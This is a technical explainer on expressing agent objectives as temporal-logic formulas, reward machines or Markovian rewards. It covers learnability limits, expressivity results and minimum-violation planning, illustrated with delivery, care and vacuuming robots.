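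The next step is to find the *accepting end components*. An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other using only those actions. If the agent keeps trying all of these actions, it visits every state in the set infinitely often. With Büchi acceptance, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. The simplest accepting end component here consists of the state (desk, Delivered) and the wait action. A robot stuck on the wet floor is also in an end component, but not an accepting one.

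Whatever the agent does, it eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. The best satisfaction probability is therefore the best probability of reaching an accepting one. If p(s, q) is this probability from place s with memory q, then

p(s, q) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′, q′)

where q′ is the memory after the robot arrives at s′. The value is 1 inside an accepting end component and 0 wherever the robot has no way to reach one. This is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting.

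Suppose the robot can reach the shelf safely and then has two routes to the desk. The short route takes two steps along the edge of the wet floor, with a 0.1 chance of slipping onto it at each step. The long route takes six steps, only one of which has a chance of slipping, 0.15. The short route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the long route with probability 0.85. The robot should take the long route, and adding more safe steps to it would not change that.

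Because the equation doesn't penalise delay, waiting at the shelf for one step leaves the best achievable probability at 0.85, so waiting also achieves the maximum. But a robot that waits forever never delivers anything. Kasenberg and Scheutz compute the probabilities with a linear program and avoid this problem by giving every maximising action some chance of being chosen, so the robot eventually moves on. The robot runs the automaton as it acts to keep track of its memory state.

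### From formula to reward

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't solve this equation and has to learn by trial and error. Most learning algorithms need a reward, so researchers translate the formula back into one. In the translation that Hahn and colleagues use, every accepting transition has a small probability 1 − ζ of leading to a new end state, where the agent receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the run continues as before. A trajectory that satisfies the formula makes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it reaches that end state with probability 1.

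However, a trajectory can also collect the reward after a few accepting transitions without satisfying the formula. Suppose the robot can reach a second desk, in an alcove, without any risk of slipping. The alcove always floods after the robot has made three accepting transitions, and there is no dry way out. A robot that goes there has no chance of satisfying the formula, but it earns the reward with probability 1 − ζ³. If ζ is 0.5, this probability is 0.875, higher than the long route's 0.85. If ζ is 0.99, it is only about 0.03. In this building, the translation gives the right answer once ζ is above about 0.53.

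Hahn and colleagues state that for every MDP and automaton, there is a threshold ζ₀ below 1. When ζ is at least ζ₀, a policy that is best at reaching the rewarded state is also best at satisfying the formula. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

Standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also needs a discount factor close enough to 1. The paper gives a value that is always high enough, but for an MDP with five states and probabilities written as fractions of whole numbers up to 10, that value is within 10⁻⁵⁸ of 1. Much lower values usually work, but the designer has no general way to know which ones. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* makes the same criticism of methods that guarantee optimal policies, saying that nobody knows how to set their key parameters in practice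 and that they need a great many samples.

A better translation can't remove this dependence entirely. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, for some formulas, no discounted reward chosen before the MDP is known gives the right optimal policy in every MDP. This holds for any discount factor, even if the reward can depend on history.

A designer can also skip the formula and write the automaton directly, with a reward on each transition. This automaton is called a *reward machine*. For the parcel task, it could have the same four memory states and give rewards of 0.2 for picking up the parcel, 1 for delivering it and −5 for touching the wet floor. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. Olivieri and colleagues note that the automaton of a finite-trajectory formula is itself a simple reward machine whose rewards are all 0 or 1. Other values allow partial credit, but the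 designer must again choose weights. With the rewards above, a robot that picks up and abandons a parcel in each of five runs collects a total of 1 before discounting, the same as the reward for one delivery.

### Why learning comes without a guarantee

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms are *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes a limited number of samples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a policy within ε of the best. The limit depends on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that most LTL formulas have no such algorithm.

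The argument starts from a tiny MDP in which the robot has two buttons. One opens a door to the desk and the other opens a trapdoor, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The formula is F desk, so pressing the door button forever satisfies it with probability 1, however small p is, and pressing the trapdoor button forever satisfies it with probability 0.

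If the robot sees either button work once, it knows what to do. If it has pressed N times and seen nothing, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, it can only guess, and half of its guesses will be wrong. To keep the chance of a wrong choice at or below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of presses is enough for every p.

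A discounted reward doesn't have this problem, because the mistake barely lowers it. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and γ is 0.9, then at p = 0.000001 even the right button has a value of only about 0.00001, so a policy that chooses the wrong one is still near-optimal. Under F desk, the same mistake lowers the value from 1 to 0.

Jothimurugan and colleagues call the underlying problem a lack of robustness, because a tiny change in the MDP can completely change the value of a policy. For example, a desk is a safe place to wait forever if it never floods, but if it has a one in a million chance of flooding at each step, it is certain to flood eventually. No finite set of observations can reliably distinguish the two cases.

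Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that is not *finitary*. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true. "The floor is dry now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. The parcel formula is not, because the robot may deliver or slip arbitrarily late. The result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without having to travel there first.

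Finitary formulas, which are decided within a fixed number of steps H, are learnable because rare events have little time to happen. Suppose the robot has to deliver within 50 steps and stay dry only during those steps. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per step then has at most a 0.00005 chance of happening, so a learner that has never seen it loses little by ignoring it. The agent can also use a simple reward, 1 after step H if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and known PAC algorithms apply.

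The same paper tested existing algorithms, including one by Hahn and colleagues, on the two-action example and on a second MDP from earlier work. In the two-action example, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of coming within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithms eventually learned good policies, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop.

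### Ways around the limit

The most direct response is to set a deadline. Plain LTL is clumsy for this because "dry for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts. Researchers have therefore designed shorter notations, such as SpectRL, which builds tasks out of "achieve this", "while ensuring that", "then" and "or". For the robot, little is lost by setting a deadline of an hour or a day, which may even be closer to what the owner wants than a promise about the infinite future.

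The other main response is discounting, and a method by Alper Bozkurt and colleagues uses two discount factors. Each step in an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts the future by γ₁, while every other step gives no reward and discounts by γ₂. A robot that stays in Delivered forever collects a total of 1 from the moment it arrives, so only the delay before delivery reduces its score. From the shelf, the short route is worth 0.81γ₂² and the long route 0.85γ₂⁶. At γ₂ = 0.9, these are 0.66 and 0.45, so the robot takes the riskier short route. It takes the long route only if γ₂ is above about 0.988.

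Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that this objective has a PAC algorithm for any fixed values of the two factors, and that reward machines do too. The result depends on a property called uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any ε, there is a number of steps H such that two trajectories that agree for the first H steps always have scores within ε of each other. Discounting makes later steps count for less and less, so if a reward machine gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the scores of trajectories that agree for the first 917 steps differ by at most 0.01. F desk is not uniformly continuous, because two trajectories can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

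The guarantee covers the discounted objective, not the original formula. Moving the discount factors closer to 1 brings the discounted objective closer to the original one, but it also increases H and therefore the number of samples needed for the guarantee. The designer therefore has to decide how much extra risk of slipping is acceptable for an earlier delivery, a decision the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

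Average reward avoids this choice because it ignores delay. If the robot earns 1 for every step in Delivered, its long-run average is 1 when it satisfies the parcel formula and 0 when it doesn't, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. But learning from average rewards has no general guarantee either, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, it also needs extra assumptions about the environment.

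Such assumptions can restore the guarantee for the original formula. If every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.01, then 161 presses are enough to give the robot a 90% chance of choosing the right button. Other algorithms assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or how long the MDP takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. These assumptions are reasonable for a factory robot with a well-understood failure rate, but harder to justify for a robot in a house full of people. A more modest algorithm runs for a set time and then reports how far from optimal its policy might be, though the reported error can be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

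### How well recent algorithms work

A more immediate problem in practice is that the agent rarely receives any reward. A robot that moves at random may never fetch the parcel and then reach the desk without slipping, so it gets no reward to learn from. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use the automaton to give the agent more feedback. Their algorithm, ACQL, uses each memory state to determine which places the agent should reach next and which it must avoid. If the agent misses its goal, ACQL relabels the run as though the goal had been the place it reached, so the agent can also learn from failed attempts. For safety, ACQL learns to predict how unsafe the worst moment ahead will be and rules out actions that would lead to a violation.

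The researchers compared ACQL with a reward machine and with logical options, a method that trains a separate policy for each goal. These are the success rates for a simulated four-legged robot:

| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal, then another | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
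| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternate between two goals and always avoid a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

The older methods did worst on tasks that combine goals with something to avoid, as the parcel task does. Much of ACQL's advantage came from relabelling. Without it, average success over all the robots and all but the last task fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. A version that predicted the sum of future violations, instead of the worst moment, succeeded in 4.6% of runs on the safety tasks, compared with 75.4% for ACQL. The researchers also trained a policy to move a robot arm to three places in order without touching the walls or table of a cabinet. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm. ACQL works only with deterministic Büchi automata, so it can't handle formulas like F G docked.

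Brozovich and colleagues replace the automaton with a network trained to predict, from the history so far, whether the agent will satisfy the formula. A second network uses the first one's internal features to choose actions. On a task where the agent had to visit several landmarks repeatedly while avoiding a forbidden landmark and another robot, it earned an average reward of 0.091. Two methods that had the automaton earned 0.072 and 0.057, although they learned faster. On two such formulas, a simple classifier could recover the true memory state from the features with more than 99% accuracy, so the network had in effect learned the automaton.

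Sometimes the formula itself makes learning hard. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. Part of the region is a trap the agent can't leave, but entering it still counts as reaching the region. The paper's system, AutoSpec, identifies which starting points lead to failure and removes them from the region. It can also add a waypoint or an alternative path. Every trajectory that satisfies the revised formula also satisfies the original.

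### When no policy can satisfy the formula

Now suppose the robot can reach the desk only by crossing the wet floor. The automaton enters Failed before the robot can bring the parcel to the desk, so it can never reach Delivered. No accepting end component is reachable, so every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0.

As with the vacuuming robot's conflicting norms, all policies are then equally good, whether the robot stays where it is, stops with the parcel at the edge of the wet floor, crosses once to deliver it, or drives around in the water forever.

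Translating the formula into a reward doesn't help, because the robot never makes an accepting transition and so never receives any reward. The proof behind Brozovich and colleagues' method doesn't apply here, because it assumes that different memory states have different chances of success, and the robot's chance is 0 whether or not it has fetched the parcel.

A tiny chance of success changes the ranking. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing without touching the water, the best policy is to fetch the parcel and try, even though the robot will almost certainly end up on the wet floor.

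## What each representation can and cannot express

Neither representation can express everything the other can. A Markovian reward cannot depend on past events that the current state leaves out. Adding memory removes this limit, but a formula can still express some preferences that no discounted reward can. A single formula, however, divides trajectories into only two classes, so it often cannot rank several imperfect policies.

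### A robot that has to remember consent

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the claim about memory with a simulated care robot. At each step, the robot either gives care or doesn't. The person has a 0.1 chance of signalling consent at each step and a 0.1 chance of withdrawing it. Otherwise the person is silent and their wishes stay the same. The robot should give care only if the person's last signal was consent:

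G ((consentGiven → (X careGiven U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → (¬X careGiven U consentGiven)))

Here "careGiven" is true if the robot gave care on the previous step, which is why the formula needs X. Once the person consents, the robot must give care at every step until the person withdraws consent, and then give none until the person consents again. A state consists of the current signal, if any, and whether careGiven is true, so there are six states.

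In each of 500 trials, a robot that had the formula demonstrated the behaviour in 30 runs of 30 steps. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from these runs, and the resulting policy acted for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin at every step.

The researchers attribute this to missing memory, as in the earlier example of the three rooms. On a step with no signal, the right action depends on the last signal, which the state doesn't record, so they conclude that no Markovian reward can produce the behaviour.

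That conclusion doesn't hold for the six states described, because careGiven can serve as the memory. The policy "obey a signal if there is one, and otherwise do what you did last time" depends only on the current state and satisfies the formula. A Markovian reward of 1 for each action that follows this policy and 0 for any other action makes the policy optimal.

The algorithm could not find this reward because it learned only one number per state, regardless of the action. The robot's action affects only whether careGiven is true on the next step, since the person signals whatever the robot does. The learned policy therefore always gives care if having careGiven true is worth more on average, never gives care if it is worth less, and is indifferent if the values are equal. Each of these policies is wrong about half the time once the person has signalled.

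The argument does hold if the state records the current signal but not the robot's last action, because all silent steps then look the same. These steps make up 80% of the total, and in the long run half of them follow consent and half follow a withdrawal. Any policy that depends only on the state is wrong on at least 40% of steps, so no Markovian reward on these states can make the right behaviour the only optimal behaviour.

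### "Add it to the state"

A designer can solve this problem by adding the person's last signal to the state, since a reward of 1 whenever the robot's action matches that signal is then Markovian. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but reply that designers cannot know in advance which parts of the past will matter to a norm the robot has yet to learn. They argue that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm, which would leave the robot little to learn. Storing the whole history would avoid the need to guess, but Arnold and colleagues had already ruled that out as impractical.

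The remaining option is to learn the memory and the objective together. Kasenberg and colleagues say their method does this, because the automaton for each candidate formula stores exactly the history the formula needs. They concede that other methods could do it too. A recurrent neural network, for example, carries information from step to step, but people would find its memory hard to interpret.

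The objection is right about what rewards can represent. An agent with a temporal logic formula also needs extra memory before it can act, which the product MDP provides. A Markovian reward on the same product states can express the consent rule too.

The reply is about learning, where it is stronger. A search over formulas tries out different memories, while standard inverse reinforcement learning keeps the states it starts with. But someone has already given the search the propositions "consentGiven" and "consentWithdrawn", as Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report testing their own learner on the consent problem, and they expected it to take a long time to find such a complex formula. The experiment therefore shows only that standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on this problem.

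### Comparing rankings instead of best policies

The reward for the six-state robot makes the right policy optimal, but a robot that neglects the person can score almost as highly. Suppose a robot gives care when the person consents but stops on the next silent step. It misses one reward, then earns 1 for every further silent step of neglect because it is repeating its last action.

Checking only the optimal policy is generally a weak test of a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal under some Markovian reward. They add that agents in complex environments rarely find the exact optimum, so a reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They therefore define a task as a ranking of all policies.

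In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. Their setting has finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies, and discounted value measured from the start state.

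In one of their examples, the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, is equally likely to start in either, and can vacuum or mop in each. Its owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other but doesn't mind which. Let K and H be the expected discounted rewards from the kitchen and the hall. The two acceptable policies then have these values:

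K(vacuum) + H(mop) and K(mop) + H(vacuum)

The two unacceptable policies have these:

K(vacuum) + H(vacuum) and K(mop) + H(mop)

Both pairs contain the same four terms and have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. The formula G ((vacuum → X mop) ∧ (mop → X vacuum)) separates the two pairs, and so does a reward machine that remembers the last action.

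Two Markovian rewards are also enough if the robot must reach a minimum on each. One can reward vacuuming and the other mopping, with each minimum set at half the most the robot could get from that reward. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones reach both minimums. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can pick it out in this way.

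Some counterexamples are less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses another of Abel and colleagues' cases, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one policy above the other, but few people would need such a ranking. Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that take a task and an environment and either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

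*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) makes the broadest comparison, covering 17 ways to state an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines, LTL and several ways of combining rewards. It defines one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The comparison assumes finitely many states and actions and a constant discount factor, and it lets LTL formulas refer to any individual transition.

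They also consider only stationary policies, which can be random but can't depend on history. This matters for temporal rules because the best policy for obeying one often needs memory. All their findings that one method *cannot* express another's rankings still hold when policies have memory, but some of their findings that one method can do so don't. For example, a robot might toss a coin at every step to choose between vacuuming and mopping, or toss it once and repeat the chosen task forever. Both policies take each action equally often on average, so a comparison based on those averages can't distinguish them, but a reward machine that rewards switching tasks can.

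### When a preference fits a single reward

Theorems about the reward hypothesis start from preferences and ask when a reward can represent them. They compare *lotteries*, which are probability mixtures of outcomes, and usually begin with four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
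- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

With finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. If the outcomes are whole trajectories, this gives each trajectory a number but does not divide the number into rewards for each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds an axiom about time for that purpose. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state a simplified version for a constant discount factor γ. For any event e and any two futures A and B, it implies that

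u(e, then A) − u(e, then B) = γ (u(A) − u(B))

where u is the utility. Putting the same event before both futures must shrink the difference between them by a factor of γ. It can never reverse which one is better.

The consent rule breaks this axiom. Let A be a future in which the robot gives care until the next signal, and B a future in which it gives none. A is better after consent, but B is better after a withdrawal. Maximising the probability of the consent formula still satisfies the other four axioms, because it is equivalent to maximising expected utility when a trajectory has utility 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if not. A preference can therefore be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense and still not fit a Markovian reward.

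### Combining objectives can create a need for memory

Even objectives that each have a Markovian reward may not combine into one. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

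| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent adds the totals the same way on the next step, it faces the same choice and plays once more. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

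Pitis proves that this is a general problem. No memoryless way of combining Markovian objectives meets all of the following conditions. Each objective, and the combination, must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If every objective is indifferent between two options, the combination must be too. The agent must be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that it ranks tomorrow's plans today the same way it will tomorrow. Every objective must have some influence, and the method must work for any objectives, including ones with different discount factors.

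A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that any combination satisfying the indifference condition must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency then requires the combination to have the same discount factor as every objective, which is impossible if the objectives' discount factors differ. If they are all equal, an ordinary weighted sum works.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one step of play, the weights on play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing again before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work now is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work, as planned. This adds only one number per objective to the state.

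This gives the preferences at the first step permanent control, even if people later change their minds. Pitis therefore also proposes gradually replacing the old weights with current ones, which gives up some consistency.

LTL can describe the best plan here with the formula play ∧ X G work, which is true of that plan and false of the other three in the table. But because the formula is false of all three, it ranks them as equally bad, although one is worth 3.18 and another 1.00.

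### Strict priorities

Some preferences violate continuity instead. Suppose people consider any chance of an accident, however small, worse than any safe outcome. Then no mixture of a good safe outcome and an accident is exactly as good as a dull safe outcome. Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition "Safety First". They keep continuity for safe outcomes and assume that an event doesn't change how people rank what comes after it, unless the event ends the run.

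Under these assumptions, the agent has to choose the policy with the highest probability of avoiding an accident, and use expected reward only to break ties. In effect, it ranks satisfying a formula above maximizing reward. If touching the wet floor is the accident, the delivery robot should take the safer long route, however much time the short one would save.

Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying every axiom except continuity correspond to lists of utilities compared lexicographically, in strict order of priority. They prove that with finitely many states and actions, and every objective discounted, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs have no such guarantee, since the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts. But the researchers' result does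 not directly cover their own safety case, because the probability of an accident is not discounted there. They acknowledge that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice.

Subramani and colleagues prove that no single number can represent a strict ranking over all random policies. If one could, the policies that share a value of the top objective would take up a range of numbers as the second objective varied, and the ranges for different values could not overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contains. This is impossible because the top objective can take any value in an interval, and there are more such values than there are fractions.

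### Functions of several rewards

A single Markovian reward cannot reproduce strict priority or some other rules for combining objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward defined on the same states and transitions, with the same discount factor, can reproduce a rule's full ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Roughly, this is because the expected total of a Markovian reward is a linear function of how often the agent makes each transition. If the ranking depends only on the totals of the separate objectives, the single reward must give equal values to any two policies with the same totals. A linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the totals, plus a constant.

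This excludes maximising the worst-off objective, counting how many objectives pass a threshold, and maximising one objective once another passes a threshold, except in trivial cases, such as when the same objective is always the worst-off. The earlier examples are consistent with the theorem. A large weight could imitate a strict priority because it had to rank only finitely many policies, and a reward at the end of the run could equal the smaller total because it depended on history.

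Skalse and Abate also show that Markovian rewards typically cannot express instructions about what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A robot can obey this without ever going back. LTL has a similar difficulty, because whether a formula is true depends only on what actually happens. A designer can add a proposition that is true wherever return is possible, but someone must first work out from the MDP which states those are.

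Designers can express far more if they can apply any function to several expected totals. Subramani and colleagues show that such functions cover every ranking that reward machines or LTL can produce. Their proof gives each transition its own reward, which is 1 when the agent makes that transition and 0 otherwise. Each expected total then measures how often the agent makes that transition, with later steps counting for less. For stationary policies, these totals determine the probability of every trajectory, so for any formula, some function of the totals gives the probability of satisfying it.

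This approach requires an enormous number of rewards, one for each possible transition between places. With 10 places and 5 actions, there are 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 transitions, and with 1,000 places and the same 5 actions, there are 5 million. Subramani and colleagues say that specifying and optimising so many rewards may be infeasible. Someone must also find the right function, which may be as hard to write down as the ranking itself.

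A single reward can achieve something similar with a numerical trick, if the designer applies a function to each run's total before averaging. Suppose there are nine transitions, numbered 0 to 8, the reward for each is its number, and the discount factor γ is 0.1. If the total is 3.052…, the agent made transition 3, followed by 0, 5 and 2. The total's digits record the entire trajectory, so a suitable function can check any formula. But computers store only a limited number of digits, and such a low discount factor would be useless for most ordinary tasks. The researchers warn that results like this depend on technicalities of the definitions and may not hold up in practice.

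### What formulas add and what they lack

The result that most clearly favours LTL concerns a robot that can stay on its dock or leave for good. Suppose it leaves with probability α at each step. Under the formula G docked, the robot scores 1 if α = 0. If α is above 0, it is certain to leave eventually, so it scores 0. The formula therefore ranks α = 0 first and all other values equal.

No discounted reward produces this ranking, because its expected total changes continuously with α. With a reward of 1 for each step spent staying on the dock and γ = 0.9, the total is 10 if α is 0, about 9.9 if α is 0.001, and about 4.7 if α is 0.1. Any reward that gave the same total for every α above 0 would also give that total for α = 0, because the total must approach its value at α = 0 as α approaches 0.

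A reward machine doesn't help. Its rewards are bounded and discounted, so almost all of the total reward comes from some fixed number of early steps, and a robot with a tiny α will probably still be docked when those steps are over.

Long-run average reward can express the preference, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning. If two policies take different routes to the desk and then both wait there forever, they have the same average. Both a discounted reward and an LTL formula can rank one route above the other.

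People may not often want the ranking that G docked produces. It places a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step no higher than one that leaves immediately. Most owners would much prefer the first robot, and discounting reflects that preference.

The limit on formulas is easier to run into. One LTL formula cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic world:

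1. If neither the world nor the policy involves chance, each policy produces exactly one trajectory from a given start.
2. The formula is either true or false of that trajectory, so its satisfaction probability is 1 or 0.
3. A strict ranking of three policies needs three different scores, but only two are available.

Suppose one policy leaves the rooms dirty for one step, another for ten steps and a third forever. G roomsClean is false for all three. A formula that allows up to five dirty steps is true for the first policy and false for the other two. Any formula gives at least two of the policies the same score. A reward of −1 for each dirty step ranks all three correctly.

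These are the results for the three main examples:

| Preference | Markovian reward | Reward machine | One LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum one room and mop the other | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never leave the dock, with every chance of leaving equally bad | No | No | Yes |
| Less dirt is better, for three deterministic policies | Yes | Yes | No |

When outcomes are random, a policy can be scored by its probability of satisfying a formula, as with the delivery robot's 0.81 and 0.85. But these scores don't measure how badly the robot breaks the rule. When some violation is certain, as in the vacuuming robot's house, every policy scores 0. A designer could write separate formulas that allow at most one, five or ten dirty steps, and prefer policies that satisfy more of them. This distinguishes small violations from large ones, but the designer then has to decide how much weight to give each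 formula.

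## Charging a cost for each violated statement

When no policy can satisfy every norm, all policies are equally bad if judged by their probability of satisfying them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed instead charging the agent a cost for every step on which it sets a norm aside, and looking for the policy with the lowest expected cost. The designer has to give each norm a weight, much as in a weighted sum of rewards. For many common norms, the two methods are the same.

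### Suspending a norm

Each norm has a weight w and its own automaton. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. If the agent keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If the agent suspends it, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had never happened, and the agent pays w. Over a whole trajectory, the violation cost of one norm is

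w(s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …)

where sₜ is 1 if the agent suspends the norm at step t and 0 otherwise. The costs of different norms add up.

If the delivery robot can reach the desk only by crossing the wet floor and cannot suspend the norm, its automaton enters Failed and every policy scores 0. If it suspends the norm for the two wet steps, the automaton stays in Fetched during the crossing and moves to Delivered when the robot reaches the desk. A robot that starts to cross at step t incurs a penalty of w(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹), while one that drives around in the water forever is penalized at every step.

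Suspension can remove a step that violates a norm, but this doesn't help when the norm requires a step the robot can't take. If there is no way to the desk, the automaton never reaches Delivered, however many steps the robot suspends. The planner searches for behaviour that every automaton accepts, so a single impossible "eventually" norm would also prevent it from comparing policies on the other norms.

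Planning works as follows:

1. The planner turns each norm into a Rabin automaton and builds one product MDP from all of them.
2. It finds the accepting end components and computes the lowest expected discounted cost of staying in each one for ever.
3. It works back from there to the other states, avoiding actions that would put every accepting end component out of reach.
4. While acting, the agent goes over its history after every step and picks the cheapest set of past suspensions that still leaves it a way to an accepting end component, counting the expected cost of what lies ahead.

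In the second step, the lowest-cost behaviour may skip a state that the automaton has to visit infinitely often. Kasenberg and Scheutz's general remedy is to take a random action occasionally. In practice, they kept only the lowest-cost actions and checked that an accepting end component remained, which worked in every domain they tried.

The fourth step exists because the agent chooses between keeping and suspending a norm before it sees what happens next. If the robot keeps its cleaning norm and the person then makes a mess, the automaton fails permanently. Reviewing the history lets the robot treat that step as suspended instead. The planner doesn't account for these corrections, so the cost it computes can be higher than the cost in hindsight. The costs Kasenberg and Scheutz report for their scenarios are calculated in hindsight and include only norms the robot actually breaks.

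Motion planning already had the idea of penalizing skipped steps, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call "weighted skipping". In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) considered a car that should stay in the right lane when something is blocking that lane. Their "level of unsafety" is the smallest total weight of the steps whose removal would make the trajectory satisfy the rule, with each step's weight multiplied by its duration. Four seconds in the left lane under a rule of weight 1 therefore count as 4. Rules can also belong to ranked classes, which the planner compares in strict order before it considers travel time. The method assumes a finite trip and a deterministic world, and Kasenberg and Scheutz removed both assumptions. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this kind of problem minimum-violation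 synthesis.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) instead rewards the robot for each formula it satisfies in full. That works for missions that conflict with each other, but it wouldn't help the vacuuming robot, which can't keep the rooms clean all the time and so would earn nothing for cleaning under any policy.

### The vacuuming robot's choices

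Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method on a simulated robot in two rooms, with a discount factor of 0.99. They weighted the norms at 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage and 40,000 for preventing injury. When given only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuumed for as long as its battery allowed and then docked, because suspending the norm for a few steps to recharge incurs a smaller penalty than running out of power and never cleaning again.

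In the other scenarios, the robot had to choose between norms:

| Situation | Cost of one option | Cost of vacuuming at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that dries in three steps | Wait: 2.9701 | 200 | Wait |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001 | 200 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | Warn, then leave it: 103.96 | 200 | Warn |

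Waiting for the puddle costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes there and cleans it. The person has a 0.125 chance of changing rooms at each step, so leaving the glass for one step costs 1 for the dirt plus 0.125 × 40,000 for the risk of injury.

In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone by then with probability 0.8. After the warning, the glass is no longer dangerous and the robot leaves it on the floor for good:

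5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

Nearly all of this is the cost of a permanently dirty floor, which depends on the discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.995 instead of 0.99, the permanent mess costs 200 and warning costs about 204, so the robot should vacuum up the glass and damage itself. The best choice changes at about 0.9949. A designer choosing the third decimal place is unlikely to consider that it could determine whether the robot makes a phone call.

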